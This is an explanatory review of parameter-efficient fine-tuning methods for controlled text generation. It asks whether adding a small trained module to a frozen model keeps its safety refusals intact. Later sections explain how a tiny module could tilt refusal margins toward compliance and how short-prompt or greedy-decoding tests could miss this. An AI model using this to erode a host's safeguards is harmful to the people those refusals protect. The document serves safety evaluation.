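# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for controlled text generation, and whether it preserves safety behaviour

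## Background: frozen models, small trained modules and two meanings of "preserve"

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for adapting a large language model to a new task without changing its original weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer freezes those weights and trains a small added module, usually with well under 5% as many parameters as the frozen model, or host. One use for such modules is controlled text generation, which means making the output carry a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone, a given topic, a set length or the absence of toxic language. Many hosts have also been trained to refuse harmful requests. Whether a host still refuses them once someone attaches a module trained for another purpose is a separate question from whether its weights are unchanged, but the word "preserve" is often used in this literature in ways that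 blur the two.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I am sleepy. I start a pot of", after which "coffee" has a probability of 0.661, "water" 0.119 and "tea" 0.057. The rest is spread over all the other tokens, with "happy" at about four in a million. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy search always picks the most likely one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks "tea". The chosen token is added to the text and the model runs again.

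Pretraining adjusts the weights, over a very large body of text, so that the token that really came next becomes as probable as possible. For a text of $n$ tokens the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th.

The network that computes these probabilities is nearly always a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Each token enters the stack as a vector (12,288 numbers in GPT-3), and each layer revises that vector in two steps.

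Attention comes first and moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. In matrix form this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Several of these "heads" run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, applying one matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function, and a second multiplication that returns the vector to its original length. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

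Adapter-based methods, including low-rank adaptation (LoRA), change the computation inside the model's layers, while prompt-based methods such as prefix-tuning add trained vectors that the attention step uses.

### From text predictor to assistant

A raw pretrained model continues text, and its training does not favour answering a question over adding more questions. Developers train it further to respond to questions and instructions, which produces an instruction-tuned model.

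Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on curated pairs of an input and a good response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to one prompt and raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO does not need the separate reward model that the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires.

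Safety training uses the same tools on different data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes RLHF and DPO as what providers typically apply before release to make a model refuse harmful requests. How much of this a given model has received varies a great deal. Taraghi and colleagues went through the documentation of four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

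- Meta's Llama 3 had safety tuning in two stages, supervised and then DPO, with some data meant to increase refusals of unsafe prompts and some meant to reduce needless refusals of borderline ones.
- For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, safety was one of several criteria in curating the post-training data.
- Google's report on Gemma describes no specific safety tuning, though safety played a part in the choice of data.
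- Mistral's documentation says outright that its model has no moderation mechanism.

So "the module preserved the host's safety behaviour" is a demanding claim about Llama and close to an empty one about Mistral.

Safety behaviour here means that an instruction-tuned model responds to a harmful request by refusing or by answering without harmful content. Harmless answers must count because developers now train models to give them. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness, so the model may give partial, non-actionable help where an older one would have refused. A study that counted only refusals would record that as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, therefore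 use two judge models in place of human raters, one to label whether the reply complied with the request and the other to label whether its content is harmful.

Papers use the term "base model" in different ways. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a raw pretrained network, the early transformer BERT. Taraghi and colleagues use it for instruction-tuned models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues use it both ways in one paper, first for a model trained only to predict the next token and later for the instruction-tuned models they fine-tune. The difference matters because a raw pretrained model has had no safety training, so it has no trained refusals to lose. The term "host" avoids the ambiguity if the writer also specifies which kind of host it is.

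### What freezing the host buys

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so during training the hardware must hold the weights, a gradient for each one (the direction in which to change it) and the optimiser's running statistics, often at higher numerical precision. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the same model. LoRA needs only slightly more than running the model does.

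*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that freezing GPT-3 and training a LoRA module cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Storage for each customised version shrinks far more, from 350 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy to 35 megabytes for a small LoRA module. A hundred versions therefore need about 354 gigabytes, for one host and a hundred modules, rather than 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Prompt-based modules can be smaller still. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) counts 20,480 trained parameters per task for a five-token prompt on a host of 11 billion parameters.

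Sharing one frozen model also changes how a provider can run a service. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, consider training a separate prefix for each user on that user's data alone. The provider can then add or delete a user by adding or deleting a small file, and can process requests from several users in one batch. Houlsby and colleagues considered a similar setting, a cloud service whose customers keep arriving with new tasks. For nine language-understanding tasks, full fine-tuning needed nine times BERT's parameters in total, while their adapters needed 1.3 times. Because the shared weights never change, training on a new task cannot damage earlier ones, a property they call "perfect memory of previous tasks".

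Finally, an operator can remove the module. If the module is stored in its own file, removing it restores the original host exactly. LoRA's update can also be merged into the host by adding it to the host's weights and storing the sum, which avoids extra computation at run time. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the update recovers the original weights, up to rounding error. But this requires a copy of the update, so someone who downloads only the merged file can't recover the original weights this way.

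### Steering what the model writes

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define controlled generation by adding a condition $C$ to the next-token formula:

$$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C).$$

Every token now depends on the desired attribute as well as on the text so far. Their example starts from a short passage about a fast-changing economy and a lively market. With the topic set to finance, the continuation describes the stock market after the opening bell, with the Dow Jones and NASDAQ slightly up. With the topic set to sports, it describes football and basketball leagues trying new business models to win a global audience.

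The text must meet the condition and also stay fluent, useful and varied. Liang and colleagues note that "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" is on topic but still a bad answer to a gardener.

Before small modules became common, researchers controlled text generation in two main ways. One was to train a whole model to respond to control codes, which are labels placed in front of the input. CTRL is the standard example. The other was to intervene during decoding. PPLM does this by following the gradients of an attribute classifier, while GeDi and DExperts use auxiliary language models to raise the probability of wanted tokens and lower that of unwanted ones.

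Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reviewed 110 papers that propose a control method and found that sentiment, topic and required keywords were the most frequent targets. Most of the twelve systems they then tested run on versions of GPT-2, a raw pretrained model from 2019. Only two are instruction-tuned models, which they steer with ordinary written prompts. This makes the evidence hard to combine, because much of what researchers know about control comes from models that never had safety behaviour. Those experiments can show that a module steers well, but they can't show what else it might disturb.

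Toxicity is a property of the wording, so controlling it is only an apparent exception. An entirely polite reply can still explain how to do something dangerous.

### Preserved weights and preserved behaviour

Li and Liang write that full fine-tuning updates all the pretrained parameters, "whereas prefix-tuning and adapter-tuning preserve them". This is true by construction, because training never changes those parameters. Removing an unmerged module therefore restores the original model.

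Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, use "preserve" in a different sense. They ask whether a model's alignment will "still be preserved after a custom fine-tuning", meaning how the tuned model responds to harmful requests. After training on ordinary instruction data with no harmful purpose, the instruction-tuned models Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers more often, though the increase was smaller than with data chosen to weaken safeguards. The main Llama experiments updated all the weights, however, so this result does not automatically apply to frozen hosts.

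Freezing a host's weights does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same once a module is attached. On input $x$, a host with weights $\theta$ gives probabilities $f_\theta(x)$ on its own and $g_{\theta,\phi}(x)$ with a module $\phi$ attached. Freezing fixes $\theta$, and therefore $f$, but it doesn't limit how far $g$ can be from $f$ on any particular input. An ordinary written prompt also changes what a model says while leaving every weight untouched. Conversely, stored weights can change without any change in behaviour. A host with a LoRA module attached and the same host with that module merged compute the same function, rounding aside, although only merging changes the stored weights.

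LoRA and adapters are initialised to preserve, or nearly preserve, the host model's behaviour at the start of training. Hu and colleagues set one of LoRA's two matrices to zero, so the initial update is zero, and Houlsby and colleagues start their adapters close to a function that returns its input unchanged. Training then moves the output away from the host's, as intended. In benign fine-tuning, where the data contain nothing harmful and were not chosen to weaken safeguards, the standard objective scores the model only on the training examples. It has no term that keeps replies to harmful prompts the same, so if they do stay the same, that is a side effect.

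There is some reason to hope for that side effect. Li and Liang trained models on news articles and tested them on sports articles. Prefix-tuning produced slightly better summaries than full fine-tuning (31.51 against 30.26 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary). They suggest that leaving the pretrained parameters alone may help a model on unfamiliar subjects, but call the reason an open question. I would not rely on this much for safety, because they used a raw pretrained model and tested summaries, not refusals.

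Reversibility lets the developer go back to the host model at any time, but it doesn't help people who talk to the model with the module attached. A customised model is only useful in that form.

The empirical question is therefore whether attaching a benignly trained module changes how an instruction-tuned model handles harmful requests. Taraghi and colleagues follow up on the work on full fine-tuning by asking whether benign PEFT causes the same weaknesses.

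Testing whether a module preserves safety behaviour requires measuring the same host model with the module off and on, using the same harmful prompts, decoding settings and judge. Attributing a change to PEFT also requires a comparison with a fully fine-tuned model trained on the same data, because the data may have caused the change. The module must also have learned its task, since a barely trained module will leave the host's behaviour intact without showing that a well-trained one would. This is part of why Vishnubhotla and colleagues want safety results reported alongside task performance.

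They also show that a judge's labels can be misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, one of their models answered harmful prompts with single characters, and the judge marked many of these replies unsafe. A sound study would check that the replies are coherent and use more than one judge and more than one prompt set. It would also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests.

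## How each method changes the model's computation, and what theory says it cannot change

Any limit on how far a module can change a frozen base model's output must come from the module's form, because freezing the weights does not impose one.

### Modules inside the layers

A bottleneck adapter is a small network that compresses a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers to $m$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function $f$, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the original:

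$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h).$$

Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in every layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. Both matrices in each adapter start near zero, so the host model's output is almost unchanged at first. Training could fail if the adapters changed it too much at the start. Because $f$ is nonlinear, an adapter can respond strongly to one kind of input and hardly at all to another.

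Adapters slow the model down because each one can run only after the step before it finishes. Hu and colleagues timed a medium-sized GPT-2 on a single 128-token input and found that adapters in Houlsby's design raised the time from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds.

LoRA adds its update to the output of an existing matrix, and merging the update into the host's weights before use removes the delay. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs,

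$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Hu and colleagues start $A$ with random numbers and $B$ at zero. The first training step therefore changes only $B$, since the gradient for $A$ is multiplied by $B$ and is zero too. They set the constant $\alpha$ to the first rank they try and then leave it alone. It isn't an innocent constant, though: He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, found that the scaling factor could affect results significantly.

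At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$, $B$ is a single column $b$, and the update is $b\,(a \cdot x)$ times a constant. The module adds $b$ to the output in proportion to how strongly the input points along $a$. Rank 16 means sixteen such pairs. So the rank limits how many directions the output can move in, but not how far it can move along them.

IA³ comes from Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. It adds no new matrices. Each layer gets three trained vectors, which multiply the keys, the values and the inner activations of the feed-forward block, number by number:

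$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k \odot K^\top)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V), \qquad W_2\,\big(l_{\text{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1x)\big).$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication and $\gamma$ is the block's nonlinear function. Every entry of the vectors starts at one, which leaves the host model unchanged. An entry of zero sets the number it multiplies to zero, and an entry of two doubles it. Since $l \odot (Wx)$ equals $(l \odot W)x$, a developer who needs only one task can fold the vectors into the weights, as with LoRA.

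Rescaling can change which token a position attends to most. Suppose a query is $(1, 1)$ and two earlier tokens have keys $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their scores are 2 and 1, so the first token gets more attention. Rescaling the keys by $l_k = (0.4, 1)$ changes the scores to 0.8 and 1, so the second token gets more.

### Trained vectors in the context

Before the first layer, a model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. In prompt tuning, the developer places $p$ extra vectors in front of the embedded text and trains only those. These vectors need not match the embedding of any real word, so gradient descent can adjust them smoothly, which it can't do with a choice between words. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector and found tight clusters such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequences as a whole made little sense.

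P-tuning places its trained vectors at chosen points in a template instead of only at the front. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, give the example of a prompt asking for the capital of Britain, where trained vectors can go on both sides of the word "Britain". They developed the method because small changes in the wording of a prompt can affect accuracy unpredictably. When they tested BERT on naming the country a place is in, adding the word "In" before the blank raised accuracy from 31.4% to 51.1%.

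During training, a small recurrent network and a feed-forward network produce the P-tuning vectors jointly, so that each vector depends on the others. The developer then keeps the vectors and discards the networks. Liu, Zheng and colleagues froze the host when they tested its knowledge of facts, but trained it along with the vectors on the SuperGLUE language-understanding benchmark. A later method, P-tuning v2, puts trained vectors in every layer (*A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, 2025), which makes it closer to prefix-tuning than to the original P-tuning.

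Prefix-tuning supplies trained keys $P_K$ and values $P_V$ to the attention step of each layer, in front of the keys and values that come from the text:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[P_K; K]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[P_V; V].$$

Li and Liang found that training these numbers directly was unstable and slightly hurt performance. They instead trained a smaller matrix and a feed-forward network that expands it into the prefix, then kept only the prefix. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) attributes much of the benefit to the shared structure this method gives the keys and values.

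In a model that reads from left to right, a soft prompt (a prompt of trained vectors) at the front is a special case of a prefix. The user's text comes after the soft prompt and cannot affect it, so the prompt's keys and values in every layer are the same for every input. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) therefore ranks prefixes as the most expressive method, followed by soft prompts and then written prompts. Any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to soft prompts and written prompts.

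### Counting the parameters

An example host model has about 7 billion parameters, with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 11,008 inner activations in each feed-forward block. At rank $r$, LoRA trains $r$ times the sum of the input and output sizes for each matrix it adapts (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). The query and value matrices are both 4,096 by 4,096.

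| Module | Calculation | Parameters | Share of host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adapters per layer, 64 wide | 64 × (2 × 64 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 64) | 33.8 million | 0.48% |
| LoRA, rank 16, query and value | 64 × 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 8.4 million | 0.12% |
| Prefix of 20 positions | 32 × 20 × 2 × 4,096 | 5.2 million | 0.07% |
| IA³ | 32 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 11,008) | 0.61 million | 0.009% |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 82 thousand | 0.001% |

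P-tuning with 20 vectors also leaves 82 thousand parameters after training. The adapter figure omits the normalisation parameters that Houlsby and colleagues also train, which add very little.

These are the sizes of the finished modules, and training can involve many more parameters. In Li and Liang's table-to-text experiments, the network that generates the prefix expands 512 numbers into all the keys and values for one position. On this host, those keys and values comprise 262,144 numbers, so a single matrix that produced them from 512 numbers would have 134 million weights, about 25 times as many as the finished prefix.

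The table also shows that parameter count is an unreliable measure of a method's power. IA³ can reorder attention within a layer, as the example with two keys showed, but the prefix cannot, even though it has more than eight times as many parameters.

### The arithmetic of a prefix

To see why, consider one attention head and one position in the text. Write $q$ for its query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the keys and values of the text it can attend to, and $k'_m$ and $v'_m$ for those of the prefix. Attention turns each score into a positive weight by taking its exponential. Let the totals be

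$$S_{\text{text}} = \sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad S_{\text{prefix}} = \sum_m e^{q \cdot k'_m/\sqrt{d}}.$$

Without the prefix, the head's output $o$ is the sum of the $v_j$, each multiplied by its exponential and divided by $S_{\text{text}}$. The prefix adds terms to the sum and enlarges the divisor to $S_{\text{text}} + S_{\text{prefix}}$. Separating the two groups of terms gives

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \sum_m \lambda_m v'_m, \qquad \lambda_m = \frac{e^{q \cdot k'_m/\sqrt{d}}}{S_{\text{text}} + S_{\text{prefix}}}, \qquad \lambda = \sum_m \lambda_m.$$

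The new output is a blend of the host's own output and an average of the prefix's values, where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. He et al. derive the same result and note that the second term closely resembles an adapter. But an adapter only adds to $h$, while a prefix also shrinks it. Since an exponential is never zero, a prefix always takes some attention away from the text, even before training. LoRA and IA³ modules start with no effect.

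*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$, but its formula for the shares has only $S_{\text{prefix}}$ in the divisor. Taken literally, that formula would make the shares always add up to one, and the model would ignore the text completely. The paper's argument depends on the full divisor, which its earlier formula for the output includes.

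With the full divisor, $\lambda$ depends on how much text there is. If all scores are equal, a prefix of $p$ positions takes $p/(p+n)$ of the attention when there are $n$ tokens of text. A trained prefix may have higher scores than the text, and an advantage of 3 multiplies the weight of each prefix position by about 20. For a prefix of 20 positions, the shares are:

| Tokens of text | Share, equal scores | Share, prefix scores higher by 3 |
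|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 17% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues argue that this trade-off explains why prefix-tuning performs poorly on modern models. A long prefix can draw most of the attention away from a short input, and the prefix has less influence when the input is long. They tested a version that takes the prefix out of the softmax and adds a separate trained term to the head's output. Across six few-shot settings, this version scored an average of 29.4 points higher than ordinary prefix-tuning and 8.1 points higher than LoRA. The result is consistent with their explanation, but some of the gain may have another cause, because they also replaced the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix.

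Dilution is not a strict limit either. To keep half of the attention, a 20-position prefix needs a score advantage of 3.9 at 1,000 tokens and 6.2 at 10,000, an increase of only 2.3 for a text ten times as long. But the table suggests that a prefix may affect the model's response to a one-line harmful request quite differently from its response to the same request at the end of a long conversation. Safety tests that use only short prompts would miss this difference.

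### Can a prefix teach the model anything new?

In the decomposition, the prefix multiplies every attention weight on the text by the same factor, $1-\lambda$. If a position gave 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 10%, which is still three to one. Petrov and colleagues' central claim is that a prefix cannot change the relative attention over the content. If the word "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other word in the text, no prefix in that layer can make it attend more to a different one.

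The added term is also restricted. With a single prefix vector, it always points in the same direction, and the text affects only its size. A prefix of $p$ vectors provides up to $p$ directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the term's direction varied much less than it could have.

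They tested the consequences on very small transformers they trained themselves. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences exactly right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Training a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%, because the pretrained head attended to the smallest digits first and the prefix could not reverse that order.

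A second model had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a prefix for one task, it did that task 90% to 98% of the time. In a 40-layer model that had learned the same four tasks, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

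On the counting task, a rank-1 LoRA module on the feed-forward blocks of a four-layer model reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%, so the form of the module mattered, not just its size. The LoRA module left the attention matrices alone, so, like the prefix, it couldn't change attention in its own layer. It did better because it could transform what each position passed on to later layers according to the content.

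Those later layers are where the claim about fixed attention needs qualifying, as Petrov and colleagues show themselves. Let $t_i$ be the host's output at position $i$ in the first layer and $\mu$ the value vector of a one-vector prefix. The output with the prefix is $(1-\lambda_i)t_i + \lambda_i\mu$. Ignoring everything between the two attention steps, and writing $H$ for the product of the second layer's query and key matrices, the second layer's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

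$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,t_i^\top H\mu + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + \lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^\top H\mu.$$

The first term is the host's score, made smaller. The third depends on the content of position $j$, so it can raise some words' scores relative to others, and relative attention can change from the second layer onwards. But unlike full fine-tuning, the prefix still can't alter $H$, which determines how the content of one position is matched with the content of another.

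Wang and colleagues reject fixed attention as the explanation for prefix-tuning's poor results. They report that prefixes significantly change the attention patterns of large models, and that longer prefixes change them more, yet the models still perform badly. This finding is compatible with the single-layer result, which assumes the same inputs to the layer, but it makes that result a weak guide to a model with dozens of layers. They attribute the effect of length to a longer prefix taking a larger share of attention, but that alone would not change the relative attention among the text tokens within a layer. Testing Petrov's claim in a deep model would require rescaling the attention on the text to add up to one before comparing it with and without the prefix.

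Petrov, Torr and Bibi themselves raised a stronger challenge in a later paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. A universal approximator can come as close as desired to any continuous function, given suitable settings. According to the summary in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head with the right prefix is enough for continuous functions, while sequence-to-sequence functions require depth proportional to the sequence length. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single untrained attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt.

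The decomposition suggests how a prefix that scores 0% on counting digits can also approximate anything. The weights $\lambda_m$ depend on the query, so with many prefix vectors the second term is an average that changes with the input. Hsu and Lai choose the prompt so that this average reproduces the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical statistical method that predicts a value by averaging stored examples and giving the nearest ones the most weight. In effect, attention looks up answers stored in the prompt. They also quantify the trade-off between prompt length, vector size and model width.

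The 2023 paper contained a similar construction, in which one trained vector makes a specially built transformer produce any chosen sequence. Petrov and colleagues argued that it does not reflect practice, because anyone who already had the table of answers would not need to train anything. They also showed that universality does not hold for every host. If a feed-forward matrix is all zeros, it destroys the information passing through it, and no prefix can restore that information. The universality result is compatible with the sorting experiments because it establishes that a suitable prefix exists for a suitable host, while the experiments show what training finds when the prefix is short and the host is ordinary.

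Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a similar limit using a different argument. They treat a model trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor that estimates how likely each task is from the text so far, and a prompt as evidence about the task. A prompt can make one familiar task far more likely than the rest, but for some target tasks the developer has to change the weights.

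### Preserved skills and changed choices

Petrov and colleagues argue from their theory that if a prefix can't give a model new skills, it won't destroy pretrained ones and can't steer the model towards new adversarial behaviour.

The theory that prefixes can only select among a model's existing skills does not imply that refusals will survive prefix-tuning. In Petrov and colleagues' four-task model, the prefix for ascending order raised accuracy on that task from about 25% to 95% and lowered it to 0% on the other three, although the weights still held all four skills. An instruction-tuned model can already either refuse a request or carry it out, so a prefix could select compliance in the same way. Petrov and colleagues come close to this point when they say that successful adversarial prompts indicate that alignment masks undesirable skills without removing them.

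### Few parameters, large effects

Evidence on task performance suggests that a module with only a thousandth of the host's parameters can still change its behaviour substantially. Lester and colleagues found that their largest host, with 11 billion parameters, performed well on SuperGLUE with a prompt of one trained vector (4,096 numbers). Smaller hosts generally needed longer prompts. They suggest that larger models need less conditioning to reach a target behaviour. If so, a fixed number of trained parameters may have more effect as hosts grow.

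Hu and colleagues used LoRA to adapt GPT-3's query and value matrices for turning questions into database queries, and accuracy was almost the same at rank 1 (73.4%) as at rank 64 (73.5%). They don't expect such a low rank to be enough for every task. For example, they say retraining the whole model could do better on a task in a language absent from pretraining.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" measured the size of the update in one of GPT-3's middle layers. At rank 4, the update to the query matrix had a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 6.91, against 61.95 for the matrix itself. But in the directions the update used, the original matrix had a norm of only 0.32, so the module made those directions about 21.5 times as strong. At rank 64, with sixteen times as many parameters, the update had a norm of only 3.57. These results cover one matrix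 in one raw pretrained model, but they show that an update's size can be a poor guide to its effect.

For refusals, a toy calculation shows why a small shift can be enough. Suppose that a reply to a harmful request begins in one of two ways, with a token that opens a refusal or a token that opens a compliant answer. The model gives each a score, called a logit, before turning scores into probabilities. If the refusal's logit is higher by a margin $m$, the chance of refusing is

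$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

When a request has a margin of 2 logits in favour of refusal, the model refuses it 88% of the time. If a module shifts the margin by 3 logits towards compliance, the margin becomes −1 and the model refuses 27% of the time. For a request with a margin of 8, the same shift only reduces refusals from 99.97% to 99.3%. In a test set split evenly between these two margins, the overall refusal rate would fall from 94% to 63%, almost entirely because of the requests with a margin of 2. The shift is the same for every request, so the drop in refusals depends mostly on how close each request was to the boundary between refusing and complying.

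The effect of a shift also depends on the decoding method. Under greedy search, the model always refuses a request with a margin of 2 after a shift of 1.9, but always complies after a shift of 3. A test with greedy search can therefore miss a shift that removes nearly all of the margin.

Such a shift needs very few parameters. A rank-1 LoRA module on the last feed-forward matrix of the 7-billion-parameter host has 15,104 parameters, about two millionths of the host's total. Its output goes almost directly into the logits, so it could move the margin a long way in either direction. Whether ordinary training would do this depends partly on where real models store refusal, which experiments have to settle. It plausibly could if every reply in a benign dataset starts by answering the request. A general shift towards answering would then improve the fit to every example, and no example would penalise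 the module for applying the shift to harmful requests too.

Some evidence suggests that a model's strong tendency to begin with a particular token can persist despite a tuned prompt. Lester and colleagues used versions of T5 that had been pretrained only to fill in gaps in text, so every output began with a special marker. They suspected that a prompt alone would have trouble overriding this. On many tasks, their mid-sized models scored 0% because they copied the input or returned nothing instead of giving a valid label, but the largest model performed well. These results give some reason to expect refusals with wide margins to survive prompt tuning, though less so in large models.

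Parameter count limits how much information a module can hold. At 16 bits per number, the 20-vector prompt stores at most 164 kilobytes, which is too little to memorise a large body of new facts. Changing how often a model refuses takes very little information, because the model can already both refuse and comply, and the module only has to make one of them more likely.

Guaranteeing that a model will still refuse harmful requests would require a limit on the size of the change. The decomposition gives such a limit for a single attention head, whose output moves by exactly $\lambda$ times the distance between $o$ and the average prefix value. For LoRA, a developer can compute the largest factor by which $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ can stretch an input once training has finished. Each figure covers only one step of the computation, so the developer would still need to know how much the remaining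 layers amplify the change and how narrow the refusal margins are on the harmful requests that users will send.

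## Experiments on steering one attribute with adapters and prefixes

A pretrained model can already write both cheerful and gloomy text, so a prefix should be good at controlling attributes if it mostly selects among things the model can already do. Experiments largely support this for both prefixes and adapters, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

### From describing tables to choosing attributes

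The first prefix-tuning experiments used tasks where the input determines the content. Li and Liang used prefix-tuning to train GPT-2 to describe tables of facts in sentences. In the E2E dataset, for example, each table lists a restaurant's name, food, price range, customer rating and location. They scored the descriptions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references, on a scale from 0 to 100. WebNLG and DART are similar datasets that cover more varied subjects.

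| Method (GPT-2 medium) | Share trained | E2E | WebNLG | DART | WebNLG, unseen subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 68.2 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 27.7 |
| Adapters | 3% | 68.9 | 54.9 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Adapters | 0.1% | 66.3 | 50.2 | 42.4 | 45.1 |
| Prefix | 0.1% | 69.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

Over the three datasets, the prefix beat adapters of the same size by 4.1 points on average. On five kinds of subject absent from the training data (last column), it beat full fine-tuning by 17.9 points. Larger adapters did even better, so the advantage isn't specific to prefixes. The advantage was also smaller on GPT-2 large, where the prefix scored 47.7 on unseen subjects and full fine-tuning scored 43.1. Freezing the base model seems to help with unseen subjects, but how much it helps varies a lot between models.

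Prefixes also did well with little data, scoring an average of 2.9 BLEU points above full fine-tuning with 50 to 500 training examples. The gap narrowed as the data grew. In one case, models fully fine-tuned on 100 or 200 examples described a coffee shop's customer rating as low when the table listed it as average, while the prefix-tuned models reported it correctly.

Summarising news articles was harder for prefixes. Full fine-tuning of BART, another raw pretrained model, scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L. A prefix with 2% as many parameters as BART scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% as many scored 35.05. Li and Liang point out that the articles were 17 times as long as the tables. The lower scores are consistent with a prefix having less influence on attention as the text gets longer, but they also note that summarising may be a more complex task.

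Ten trained vectors placed only at the input, as in prompt tuning, scored 62.2 on E2E, against 69.7 for the full prefix. Using twenty did not help (61.9). At least on this base model, supplying keys and values to every layer improved the score substantially.

An ordinary prefix is the same for every input. Clive, Cao and Rei (2021), in *CONTROL PREFIXES for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, kept this general prefix and added a second one that depends on a label. The label can describe the input, such as the category of a table, or the wanted output, such as how long a simplified sentence should be relative to the original. For label $r$, the keys in each layer become

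$$[C_{r,K};\ P_K;\ K],$$

where $C_r$ is the control prefix for that label and $P$ is the general prefix. The values change in the same way. During training, the same networks generate the general prefix and all the control prefixes, because giving the control prefixes networks of their own made training unstable. The finished modules add between 0.1% and 3% to the host's parameters.

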